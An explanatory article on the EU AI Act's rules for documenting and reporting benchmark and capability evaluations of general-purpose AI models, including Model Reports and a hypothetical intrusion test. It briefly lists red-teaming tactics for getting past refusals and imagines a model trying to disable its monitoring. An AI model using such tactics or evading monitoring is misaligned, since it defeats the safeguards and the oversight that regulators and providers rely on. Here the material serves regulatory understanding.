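# Benchmark and capability evaluation disclosure for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

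## What are general-purpose AI models, benchmarks and capability evaluations under the AI Act?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns AI systems that organisations use for a specific purpose, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. Companies that supply these models in the EU must document how they tested them. Companies that supply the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, and report the results to the AI Office. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

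The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes these models as the basis for a range of downstream systems. A flaw in one model can therefore reach every product that contains it, which is why they have their own rules. The law accordingly distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface, according to the Commission's answers to common questions. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. The law's testing duties for general-purpose AI apply to the model.

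### The legal definitions

Under the AI Act, a **general-purpose AI model** is one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The definition, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, applies however the developer distributes the model. Models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping fall outside the definition until they reach the market.

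A **provider** is the company, person or public body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company can be a provider even if it gives its model away or is based outside Europe. A **downstream provider** builds an AI system around a model, whether its own or another company's.

A model has **high-impact capabilities** when its abilities match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This threshold rises whenever the leading models improve. Because the definition refers to "recorded" capabilities, applying it requires some measurement of what the leading models can do.

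Under the AI Act, a **systemic risk** must meet three conditions. First, it must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which excludes faults that small models share, such as getting a train time wrong. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of products that use the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives these examples: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

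OpenAI's current flagship model in ChatGPT is a reasonable example of a model with systemic risk. The Act's definition is built around the most advanced models, and training this one almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the amount above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model that runs on a good laptop, is an example of a general-purpose model without systemic risk. It has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. It can still chat, translate and write code, so it remains a general-purpose model, but without the extra duties that apply to models with systemic risk. Both classifications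 are interpretations of the Act, not Commission decisions.

### How a question becomes a score

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might have 500 multiple-choice questions on computer security. In one question, the model has to pick which of four lines in a twelve-line program, labelled A to D, would let an attacker read memory that should be off limits. The tester's software puts the question in a template, typically with an instruction to reason first and finish with a single letter, and sometimes with a few solved examples. The model receives this prompt and returns three paragraphs of reasoning and the letter C. A short script extracts the letter and records a 1 if it matches the answer key and a 0 otherwise. If the model had written "the third option" instead, a strict script might have recorded a 0 for a correct answer.

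The software adds up the marks, so a model that gets 430 of 500 questions right scores 86%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so that is the effective bottom of the scale.

Longer tasks need other scoring rules. If the model has to repair a faulty program, software can run tests on the repaired version. If it has to write an essay, a person or another model grades the text against a marking guide. Testers also decide how many attempts to allow, which can change the score considerably. Suppose a model solves a task 60% of the time and each attempt is independent. If at least one success in four attempts counts as a pass, its expected score on that task rises from 60% to 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. Two testers can therefore publish quite different percentages for the same model on the same benchmark without either making a mistake.

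### Other kinds of evaluation

Benchmarks make it easy to repeat tests and compare models, but they cover only what their designers thought to test. "Model evaluation" is the broader term for any method of testing a model to assess risk. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), a plain-language summary of the EU's voluntary rulebook for providers, lists benchmarks as one of several methods for evaluating models with systemic risk.

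In **adversarial testing**, also known as red-teaming, testers act as attackers. If a model normally refuses to write a tool for breaking into a company's network, the testers might rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or pretend to have the company's permission. The most useful result is often a description of what got past the safeguards and how much effort it took.

A **human uplift study** is an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, such as breaking into a practice network, but let only one group use the model. If 45% of that group succeed, compared with 30% of the other, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Unlike a question set, such a study can show whether the model helps people do more than they could with a search engine and a textbook. The result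 depends heavily on who the volunteers are and what the comparison group may use, and these studies are slow and expensive.

**Open-ended testing** has no answer key. Testers might give a model a computer, some tools and a broad goal, then study what it does. The Code includes this kind of testing to find abilities or behaviour that nobody had predicted. The findings can be important but hard to compare between models.

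The Code's list also includes simulations, "model organisms" (models in which researchers deliberately create a flaw to study it) and proxy evaluations, which use stand-in tasks where the real material is too sensitive to test with.

All these methods involve a distinction between **capability** and **propensity**. Capability is what a model can do when testers draw out its best performance, while propensity is what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to invent a convincing academic reference, but a separate test is needed to find out how often it does so when a user asks for a source that does not exist. To measure capability, testers supply tools, computing time and repeated attempts, because a poor result may only mean that they did not do enough to draw out the model's ability. To measure propensity, they keep conditions close to ordinary use and count how often the behaviour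 appears.

Whether capability or propensity matters more depends on the risk. When a criminal wants help with a cyberattack, they supply the intention, so the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards matter most. Propensity matters much more when the concern is that a model will act against its operators' wishes. Under the Code, providers evaluate both, along with the model's affordances (the tools and access available to it) and its effects in use.

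### What the Act uses results for

Evaluation results have three uses under the Act: classifying models, documenting them and assessing systemic risk.

Classification decides which providers have the extra duties. *Article 51*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers models with high-impact capabilities, as measured by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also classify a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the law) on the same site, the thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk.

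Documentation duties apply much more widely. Article 53 requires providers to keep a technical file on each model, including its testing process and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Providers must also give downstream providers the information needed to build on the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these duties unless the model has systemic risk.

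Risk assessment is the most demanding use of evaluations, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks they find. Signatories of the Code record this work in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office.

The imaginary 86% on the security benchmark could serve all three purposes, but not equally well. Classification requires a score that ranks models fairly, but such a score may contain very little of the evidence about harm that risk assessment requires. Researchers advising the Commission have treated the two problems separately. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* applies principal components analysis, a statistical method for condensing related measurements, to scores from many existing benchmarks. This produces a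 few general measures of capability that could identify the most advanced models. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes two triggers for closer assessment, one based on capability results and one on safety benchmarks, and describes the available safety benchmarks as still in development.

### The institutions

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. National authorities supervise many AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, as a recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) confirms. The evaluation unit in Brussels had only 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement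 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists supports the AI Office and had held its first meeting by early August 2026, according to the European Commission. The panel can alert the Commission to a model that may deserve classification, but the Commission decides. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. His subjects include model testing and evaluation.

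The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's in-house science service and has no enforcement role. According to the European Commission, it studies benchmarking methods and ways of categorising general-purpose models. It also published the outside studies on classification and safety benchmarks. The European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) presents these and other studies as input to policy under the Act, but their proposals do not bind providers.

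### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's short provisions into detailed commitments. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover providers of general-purpose models generally. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk and contains nearly all the detail on evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

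Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office may still find that a signatory that keeps every commitment has broken the Act. EU product law gives stronger protection to companies that follow an official harmonised standard. Under this "presumption of conformity", they count as compliant with the rules the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A recital in the European Union's 2026 regulation states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant that presumption. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding implementing act. The Commission must instead assess whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publish its view.

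### The timetable

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed none of these dates, including the start of the duties for general-purpose models and the 2027 deadline for older models. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. News of a "delay" to the AI Act refers to the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, which the European Union postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Llama 3.1 8B has until the 2027 deadline because it has been on the market since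 2024.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The AI Office spent that year collecting information from providers of the most advanced models and discussing their risk assessments with them. The Commission still describes such talks as its first tool of choice. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

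## Which evaluation results does the AI Act require providers to document?

Much of what the AI Office can request should already be in the provider's technical file. For a model with systemic risk, the file must include evaluation results and an explanation of how the provider obtained them. The law is less clear for other general-purpose models. Article 53 includes evaluation results in every provider's documentation, but the annex that sets out the minimum contents lists them only for models with systemic risk. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a provider to publish a score.

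### The technical file

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to draw up technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. The documentation includes the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The 2026 amendments left this text unchanged. The documentation must contain at least the information in Annex XI.

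Annex XI has two sections. Section 1 applies to all providers "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which suggests that a small, low-risk model needs less documentation. Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk and has no such qualification, although two of its three items are required only "where applicable".

| Subject | Section 1: all providers | Section 2: extra for models with systemic risk |
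|---|---|---|
| The model | Intended tasks, use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, licence | How the software components fit together |
| Development | Design choices, training methods, computation and energy | Adaptations such as fine-tuning |
| Data | Type, origin, quantity and selection of the data for training, testing and validation | None |
| Evaluation strategy | None | Criteria, metrics and the method for finding limitations |
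| Evaluation results | None | Results, from public protocols and tools or from other methods |
| Adversarial testing | None | Measures for internal or external testing |

Section 1 therefore does not mention evaluation results, and it refers to testing only in connection with data. A provider that ran the imaginary security benchmark would have to describe the 500 questions and where they came from, but Section 1 would not require it to report that the model got 430 of them right.

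### Must every provider record its results?

Because the article and its annex don't match, the requirement can be read in two ways. Under the narrower reading, the provider of an ordinary model must document only the items in Section 1. The heading of Section 2, "Additional information", suggests this reading, because evaluation results would hardly be additional if every provider already had to record them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is consistent with it too, since it describes the file as documentation "including details of the development process" and doesn't mention results.

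On the broader reading, every provider must document its evaluation results because Article 53 lists them without limiting the duty to models with systemic risk. The annex sets only the minimum, since Recital 101, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls the contents of the annexes a "minimal set of elements".

Lawyers do not always mention the problem in their summaries. Taylor Wessing's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's table of duties that predates the Code, includes "the results of its evaluation" in the file that all providers must keep. But its list of the file's minimum contents includes evaluation results only among the additional items for models with systemic risk, and it does not comment on the difference.

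The broader reading is more convincing. A list of minimum contents is a weak reason to ignore the wording of the article it supplements, and the two texts are consistent if "additional" refers to the level of detail. Every provider would then record the results it has, and providers of models with systemic risk would also explain their criteria, metrics and methods. This is an interpretation, though, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle it.

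Even the broader reading may require very little documentation. An ordinary provider could write only "86% on the security benchmark", without recording how many attempts the model had at each question. Article 53 also contains no separate duty to run evaluations. It seems to be written on the assumption that providers test their models, so a company that did little testing would have few results to record.

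The Commission could clarify which evaluation results providers must document without a new law from Parliament and the member states. Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII through delegated acts, which are Commission rules that adjust technical parts of a law. Article 53(5) also lets it set measurement methods that make documentation "comparable and verifiable". That provision specifically mentions computation and energy use, but not benchmark scores.

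### The Code's Model Documentation Form

The Transparency Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a Model Documentation Form, which signatories may use to record everything the chapter requires. In their introduction, Oliver and Bommasani, who led the working group on transparency, present the form as a way to compile the information for Article 53 and its annexes in one place.

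No field in the form is for a model's results on capability or safety tests. Three fields come close:

- The provider lists any extra materials it makes available, such as its evaluation code. This could help someone repeat a test, but the provider does not have to state the result.
- The provider gives the size of its testing data, along with a general description of what the data covers.
- The provider reports a "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference", meaning the number of operations the model needs for a set task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. This measures how much computing the model uses, which has nothing to do with how well it performs.

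The Code's Transparency Chapter covers only Section 1 of Annex XI and Annex XII, and leaves Section 2 of Annex XI to the Safety and Security Chapter. In effect, the drafters followed the narrower reading. A signatory whose model has no systemic risk can complete every field of the Model Documentation Form without recording any evaluation results.

That signatory runs little practical risk. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission confirmed that the Code addresses both sections of Annex XI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that enforcement against signatories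 will focus on whether they follow the Code. The AI Office can still request additional information that it needs for its work. Keeping the results takes a provider very little effort and protects it if the broader reading prevails.

The form also adjusts the level of detail to the recipient. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the AI Office would see the exact number of parameters, while national authorities and downstream companies would see only a range of 5 to 15 billion. The AI Office receives the amount of training computation to two significant figures and national authorities receive only its order of magnitude, while downstream companies do not receive this information.

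Signatories must have this documentation ready when they place the model on the market, update it when the model changes, and keep earlier versions until ten years after that date. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider normally revises the existing documentation. If another company modifies the model heavily enough to become a provider, its Article 53 documentation covers only the modification.

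### What downstream companies receive

Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to give downstream companies enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The minimum list in Annex XII does not include evaluation results. It covers mostly practical details, such as the model's intended tasks, use policy, licence, technical requirements, maximum input and output sizes, and the type and origin of its data.

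Suppose a company wants to build a tool that summarises German medical letters. It can learn from the standard information that the model accepts text and how long a letter can be, but not how often the model leaves out a drug allergy.

Under the Code, signatories provide further information on request if a downstream company needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to meet its own duties under the Act. They must normally reply within 14 days. The German company could reasonably ask for results on medical text or on German, but the provider may protect its trade secrets and cannot supply results from a test it never ran. The company will probably have to test the model on its own letters anyway.

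### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the requirements for a technical file and downstream information, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. They are exempt on the grounds that the release itself provides transparency. This is partly true for evaluation, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run a benchmark. But the provider's own tests may have included expensive experiments or early versions of the model that nobody outside the company can examine.

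To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute it, and the provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on use. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if it permits only research or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama 3.1 8B probably falls outside the exemption, even though most people can download it for free.

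A provider also does not qualify for the exemption if it charges for the model or offers it only on a website that shows users paid advertisements. It can still qualify if it sells optional support.

A provider that qualifies for the exemption must still publish some information about performance. The Commission's guidelines state that the public information on use should cover the model's capabilities and limitations "as a minimum". A general description seems to be enough, since the guidelines do not mention scores. The provider of a closed model, by contrast, can limit this information to its customers.

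The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the same family, has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8B version. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. If that presumption holds, Meta must provide the AI Office with full documentation for the model, regardless of its licence.

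### What Article 55(1)(a) requires

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models as well as document the results. Requiring developers to evaluate their models is unusual internationally. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions it covered. Only two binding evaluation requirements, Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI, applied to the company that built the model.

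Article 55 of the EU AI Act first requires providers to "perform model evaluation", so a provider must test the model or arrange for someone else to do so. Design documents alone would not be enough. The requirement sets no pass mark. A model that scores very high on a test of cyberattack skills does not breach it, although the result may oblige the provider to reduce the risk under the next provision.

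The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools". The Act does not define "standardised", but its most natural meaning is that the procedure is fixed and described well enough for someone else to repeat it. A protocol is a written test procedure that covers, for example, the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring. Tools include the software that runs the test. Article 55 names no particular protocol or tool, and Annex XI allows providers to document results from "other evaluation methodologies" as well as public ones, so a company's own method can count, at least for documentation.

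Those protocols and tools must also reflect "the state of the art", so a test that was adequate two years ago may no longer be. The two requirements are in tension because testers need time to agree on a standard method, and by then it may no longer be adequate for the best models. A benchmark on which every leading model scores 99% is easy to repeat but almost useless for comparing them. The Code tends to favour newer methods. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods, and promised to take this into account during enforcement.

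The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing. Annex XI requires a description of the testing measures only "where applicable", but Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory, so a provider cannot rely on that phrase to leave the description out. The annex allows internal testing, external testing or both.

The required testing must serve the purpose of "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", so a red-team exercise that only checks whether a chatbot insults customers would not qualify. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points to the Code for practical detail. The Code requires rigorous evaluations that target specific systemic risks, start from scenarios of how harm could occur and match how people are likely to use the model.

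The guidelines suggest that providers that do not follow the Code carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with those in the Code. The guidelines also warn that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Who can see the results

Most of these duties require providers to keep documents and hand them over on request. The provider keeps the technical file until the AI Office requests it or a national authority needs it, for example to check a high-risk system that uses the model. Under the Code, national authorities request the file through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary.

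Articles 53 and 55 do not require providers to send evaluation results regularly without a request, although providers must report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Code, signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The Commission expects non-signatories with such models to report on their own initiative too.

The Act requires providers to publish even less. Article 53 requires them to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but this summary need not contain any test results. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) interprets the article as requiring the summary to be on the same website as the model. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin described the lack of available summaries as the most prominent challenge in its research. The Transparency Chapter only encourages signatories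 to consider publishing their other documentation. Articles 53 and 55 do not require a company to publish benchmark scores when it releases a model.

When authorities receive documents, the EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires them to protect trade secrets, source code and public security, keep the data secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. They may still issue warnings and, under suitable agreements, share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. Providers may publish their own results.

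Article 78 does not let a provider refuse a valid request because the answer contains a trade secret; the authority receives the information and must then protect it. Critics still worry that secrecy will weaken supervision. According to a 2025 article on the Oxford Law Blogs, regulators must meet a "strictly necessary" test, while companies can often block access merely by claiming confidentiality. The blog article applies this test to disclosure, but Article 78 applies it to what authorities may request, so a provider could use it to dispute the scope of a request.

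The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) supports this view. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, it lets the Commission require companies to identify the passages they consider confidential. Its rules on access to the case file also leave the Commission free to use and disclose information necessary to prove an infringement. Trade secrets are a greater obstacle for downstream companies, because Article 53 expressly protects trade secrets when it sets out what those companies receive. Articles 53 and 55 give independent researchers no right to see the results.

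The table below shows what each kind of provider must document about evaluation.

| Provider | What it documents | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, not exempt | Testing process and, on the broader reading, results | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Ordinary model, not exempt | Information on capabilities and limitations, with no scores on the minimum list | Downstream companies | Standard information without a request; under the Code, extra information normally within 14 days |
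| Exempt open-source model | Capabilities and limitations, as part of the information on use | Everyone | When the provider releases the model |
| Model with systemic risk, under any licence | Results, criteria, metrics, limitations and adversarial testing | AI Office and national authorities | On request; signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report |
| Model with systemic risk, under any licence | The same information for customers as for an ordinary model | Downstream companies | As for an ordinary model |
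| Modified model whose modifier becomes a provider | Information on the modification; Article 55 duties also apply if the model has systemic risk | As for the matching type of model above | As for the matching type of model above |

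## What must a provider tell the AI Office about a model with systemic risk?

A provider that has signed the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model with systemic risk. In the report, the provider gives all the evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, explains how it obtained them and justifies its decision to release the model. This requirement comes from Commitment 7 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter; the Act itself does not mention Model Reports.

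### What goes into a Model Report

Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and training, the versions on offer, and how people use the model or probably will. This includes any use by the provider to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The provider must also explain which principles it intends the model to follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. This explanation includes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

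Measure 7.2 requires the provider to explain in detail why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, normally by reference to risk tiers it has set itself, and how large a safety margin it has allowed. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. For example, if a provider argues that its model is safe because a filter blocks requests for malware, it should list the discovery of a reliable way around the filter as one of these conditions. The provider must also describe how it decided to proceed, and whether governments, external evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

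Measure 7.3 contains most of the remaining requirements. The provider explains how it identified the risks, what its modelling of harmful scenarios showed, and how likely and severe it expects the harm to be. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. It describes the safeguards, their limitations, and its protection against theft of the model. It also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ.

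Finally, Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risks more broadly, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The AI Office would struggle to learn about these from outside the company, and they are among a provider's most valuable secrets, which is one reason the confidentiality rules in Article 78 matter so much to signatories.

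A provider can refer to documents it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating them. It can also cover several models in one Model Report if its work on one model can't be understood without reference to the others.

### The evaluation results

Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so a provider that ran a cyber test under six different settings cannot report only the lowest score. But the provider makes the first judgement about which results are relevant. A general programming benchmark might reveal something about a model's ability to write malware, but a provider could treat it as a measure of usefulness and leave it out. The AI Office would then have to find out about the test and request the result.

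For each relevant evaluation, the provider describes:

- how it ran the evaluation
- the tests and tasks involved
- how it scored them
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines (where applicable), between versions of the model and between test settings.

The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. For a long task, a sample could be a complete record of one attempt by the model.

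Five random samples may not reveal much. If a software fault ruined 10% of the attempts, five samples would have only about a 41% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.9⁵), while 50 samples would have a chance of over 99%. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it probably should for any result on which the release decision depends. The provider must also submit any individual attempt that materially affects the understanding of a risk. This matters for rare behaviour because if a model tried to disable its monitoring once in 500 attempts, five random samples would almost certainly miss it.

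The last of these items, in Measure 7.3(1)(g), is a description of the access and resources that internal and external testers had. Testers given only two days with a heavily safeguarded version of the model would not learn much about its capabilities.

### A worked example

Imagine that a provider tests whether its new model can break into a company's network. The provider, the model and all the numbers here are hypothetical. In its barest form, the entry might be:

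> Network intrusion evaluation: 62%

The AI Office could not tell from this result whether the model is dangerous, or even what the model did 62% of the time. The next table shows the same result with the information that Measure 7.3(1)(e) to (g) requires.

| Required item | Hypothetical entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The model solved 31 of 50 tasks (62%) at least once in ten attempts; 190 of all 500 attempts succeeded (38%) | How much the score depends on repeated attempts |
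| How the provider ran the test | A simulated network with no human defenders; a limit of 5 million tokens per attempt, which stopped 93 of the 310 failed attempts | How far the test differs from a real attack, and whether the limit lowered the score |
| Tests and tasks | Each task is to copy a protected file; the model solved 19 of 20 easy tasks, 11 of 20 medium and 1 of 10 hard | Whether easy tasks account for most of the score |
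| Scoring | A script records 1 if the model copies the file and 0 otherwise | Whether near misses count as complete failures |
| Elicitation | A version without safety training, with standard hacking tools and three weeks of work on prompts, but no fine-tuning | Whether a skilled attacker could get more out of the model |
| Human baseline | At least one of five professional security testers solved 36 of the 50 tasks (72%) | Whether the comparison is fair, given that the model had ten attempts and the professionals had five between them |
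| Other versions | The previous model solved 11 tasks (22%); the new model with its safeguards on solved 4 (8%) | How fast the ability is growing, and how much depends on the safeguards |
| Other settings | With a limit of 1 million tokens, the model solved 22 tasks (44%) | Whether more computing time would raise the score further |
| Samples | Records of five random attempts, one of which ended when the test software crashed | Whether recorded failures were the model's own |
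| Testers' access | The internal team had 25 business days and the version without safety training; the external evaluator had 10 days and only the safeguarded version | Whether the outsiders had a fair chance to find more |

The full entry suggests that 62% probably underestimates what the model can do on these tasks. The score rose from 44% to 62% when the provider allowed more tokens, and the higher limit still cut off almost a third of the failed attempts. A software crash caused at least one failure. One crash in five samples could mean that crashes were common or that the provider happened to pick a rare one, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask for more samples.

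The result is less alarming because the network had no defenders and the model solved only one of the ten hard tasks. How much danger remains depends on who might use the model and what obstacles they would face.

The 8% score was measured with safeguards on, so the provider's case for release depends heavily on them. The AI Office would therefore want to read the description of the safeguards closely, especially their limitations. It might also question the external evaluation, because the outside evaluator had 10 business days and the Code gives at least 20 as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

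### Reports from external evaluators

Signatories must normally also have independent external evaluators test the model. They are exempt if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report includes any available reports from external evaluators and independent security reviewers. The provider must also explain why it chose its external evaluators or, if it used none, which exception applies.

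External reports give the AI Office an account of the model that the provider did not write. But their value depends on what "available" covers, because the provider submits them only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators control publication. An evaluator might produce only a private slide deck, or sign a contract that restricts what it can share. As a partial remedy, the Code lets the provider arrange for external evaluators to send information about their access directly to the AI Office, instead of the provider describing it. In the example above, the evaluator could then explain in its own words what it was unable to test in ten days.

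### When the Model Report is due

The provider must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may redact only what national security laws require it to withhold. The Code does not require the provider to wait for the AI Office's approval, so the AI Office may receive the report on the same day the public gets the model.

The provider can also send the full document up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version contains the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risks, but does not have to include the detailed evaluation results. If a provider released a model on Monday 1 March 2027, the AI Office might not see those results until 22 March.

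The AI Office receives one document earlier, the Safety and Security Framework, in which signatories set out how they assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. Signatories must finalise it at least two weeks before they place the model on the market and share it with the AI Office within five business days of finalising it. The AI Office should therefore know a provider's criteria before release, even if it does not yet know how the model performed against them.

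### When the provider must update it

A provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a serious incident, a change in how people use the model, and a change in the model's abilities, such as from new tools or more computing time. This update is separate from the report on a serious incident, which is due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

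The justification can also fail when the model has not changed. One trigger is a development that materially undermines an evaluation's "external validity", meaning how well its results indicate what the model does outside the test. Another is a major improvement in evaluation methods. If independent researchers used better tools to raise the hypothetical model's score on the 50 tasks from 62% to 90%, the provider would have to reassess the risk because its original evidence would be out of date.

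If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the update before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. It then has five business days from its own internal approval to share the update. A slow internal process could therefore delay the update considerably without breaking the five-day rule, and the AI Office would have to argue that the delay was unreasonable.

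There is also a regular deadline. For a model that is among its most capable on the market, the provider must send an updated Model Report at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last version.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

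OpenAI, a signatory, describes this duty more loosely. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), it undertakes to "determine whether to update" the Model Report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exception does not include the word "materially", and it also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged. If OpenAI gave a model access to new tools without changing its underlying abilities, the Code would require the six-monthly update, but OpenAI's wording might not.

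The difference may be smaller in practice. OpenAI also promises an update if new uses or integrations materially increase risk and undermine its justification for release. The published document is a summary of the framework that the AI Office receives, and the full version may follow the Code more closely.

### What the provider keeps on file

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep more detailed documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations, including their strategies and results, and the safety mitigations. These contents correspond closely to the additional information in Section 2 of Annex XI. The provider must keep the documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market.

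Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods. They do not have to collect this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it.

These records are relevant to a criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026). The paper argues that safety claims rest on judgement calls, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that providers do not have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

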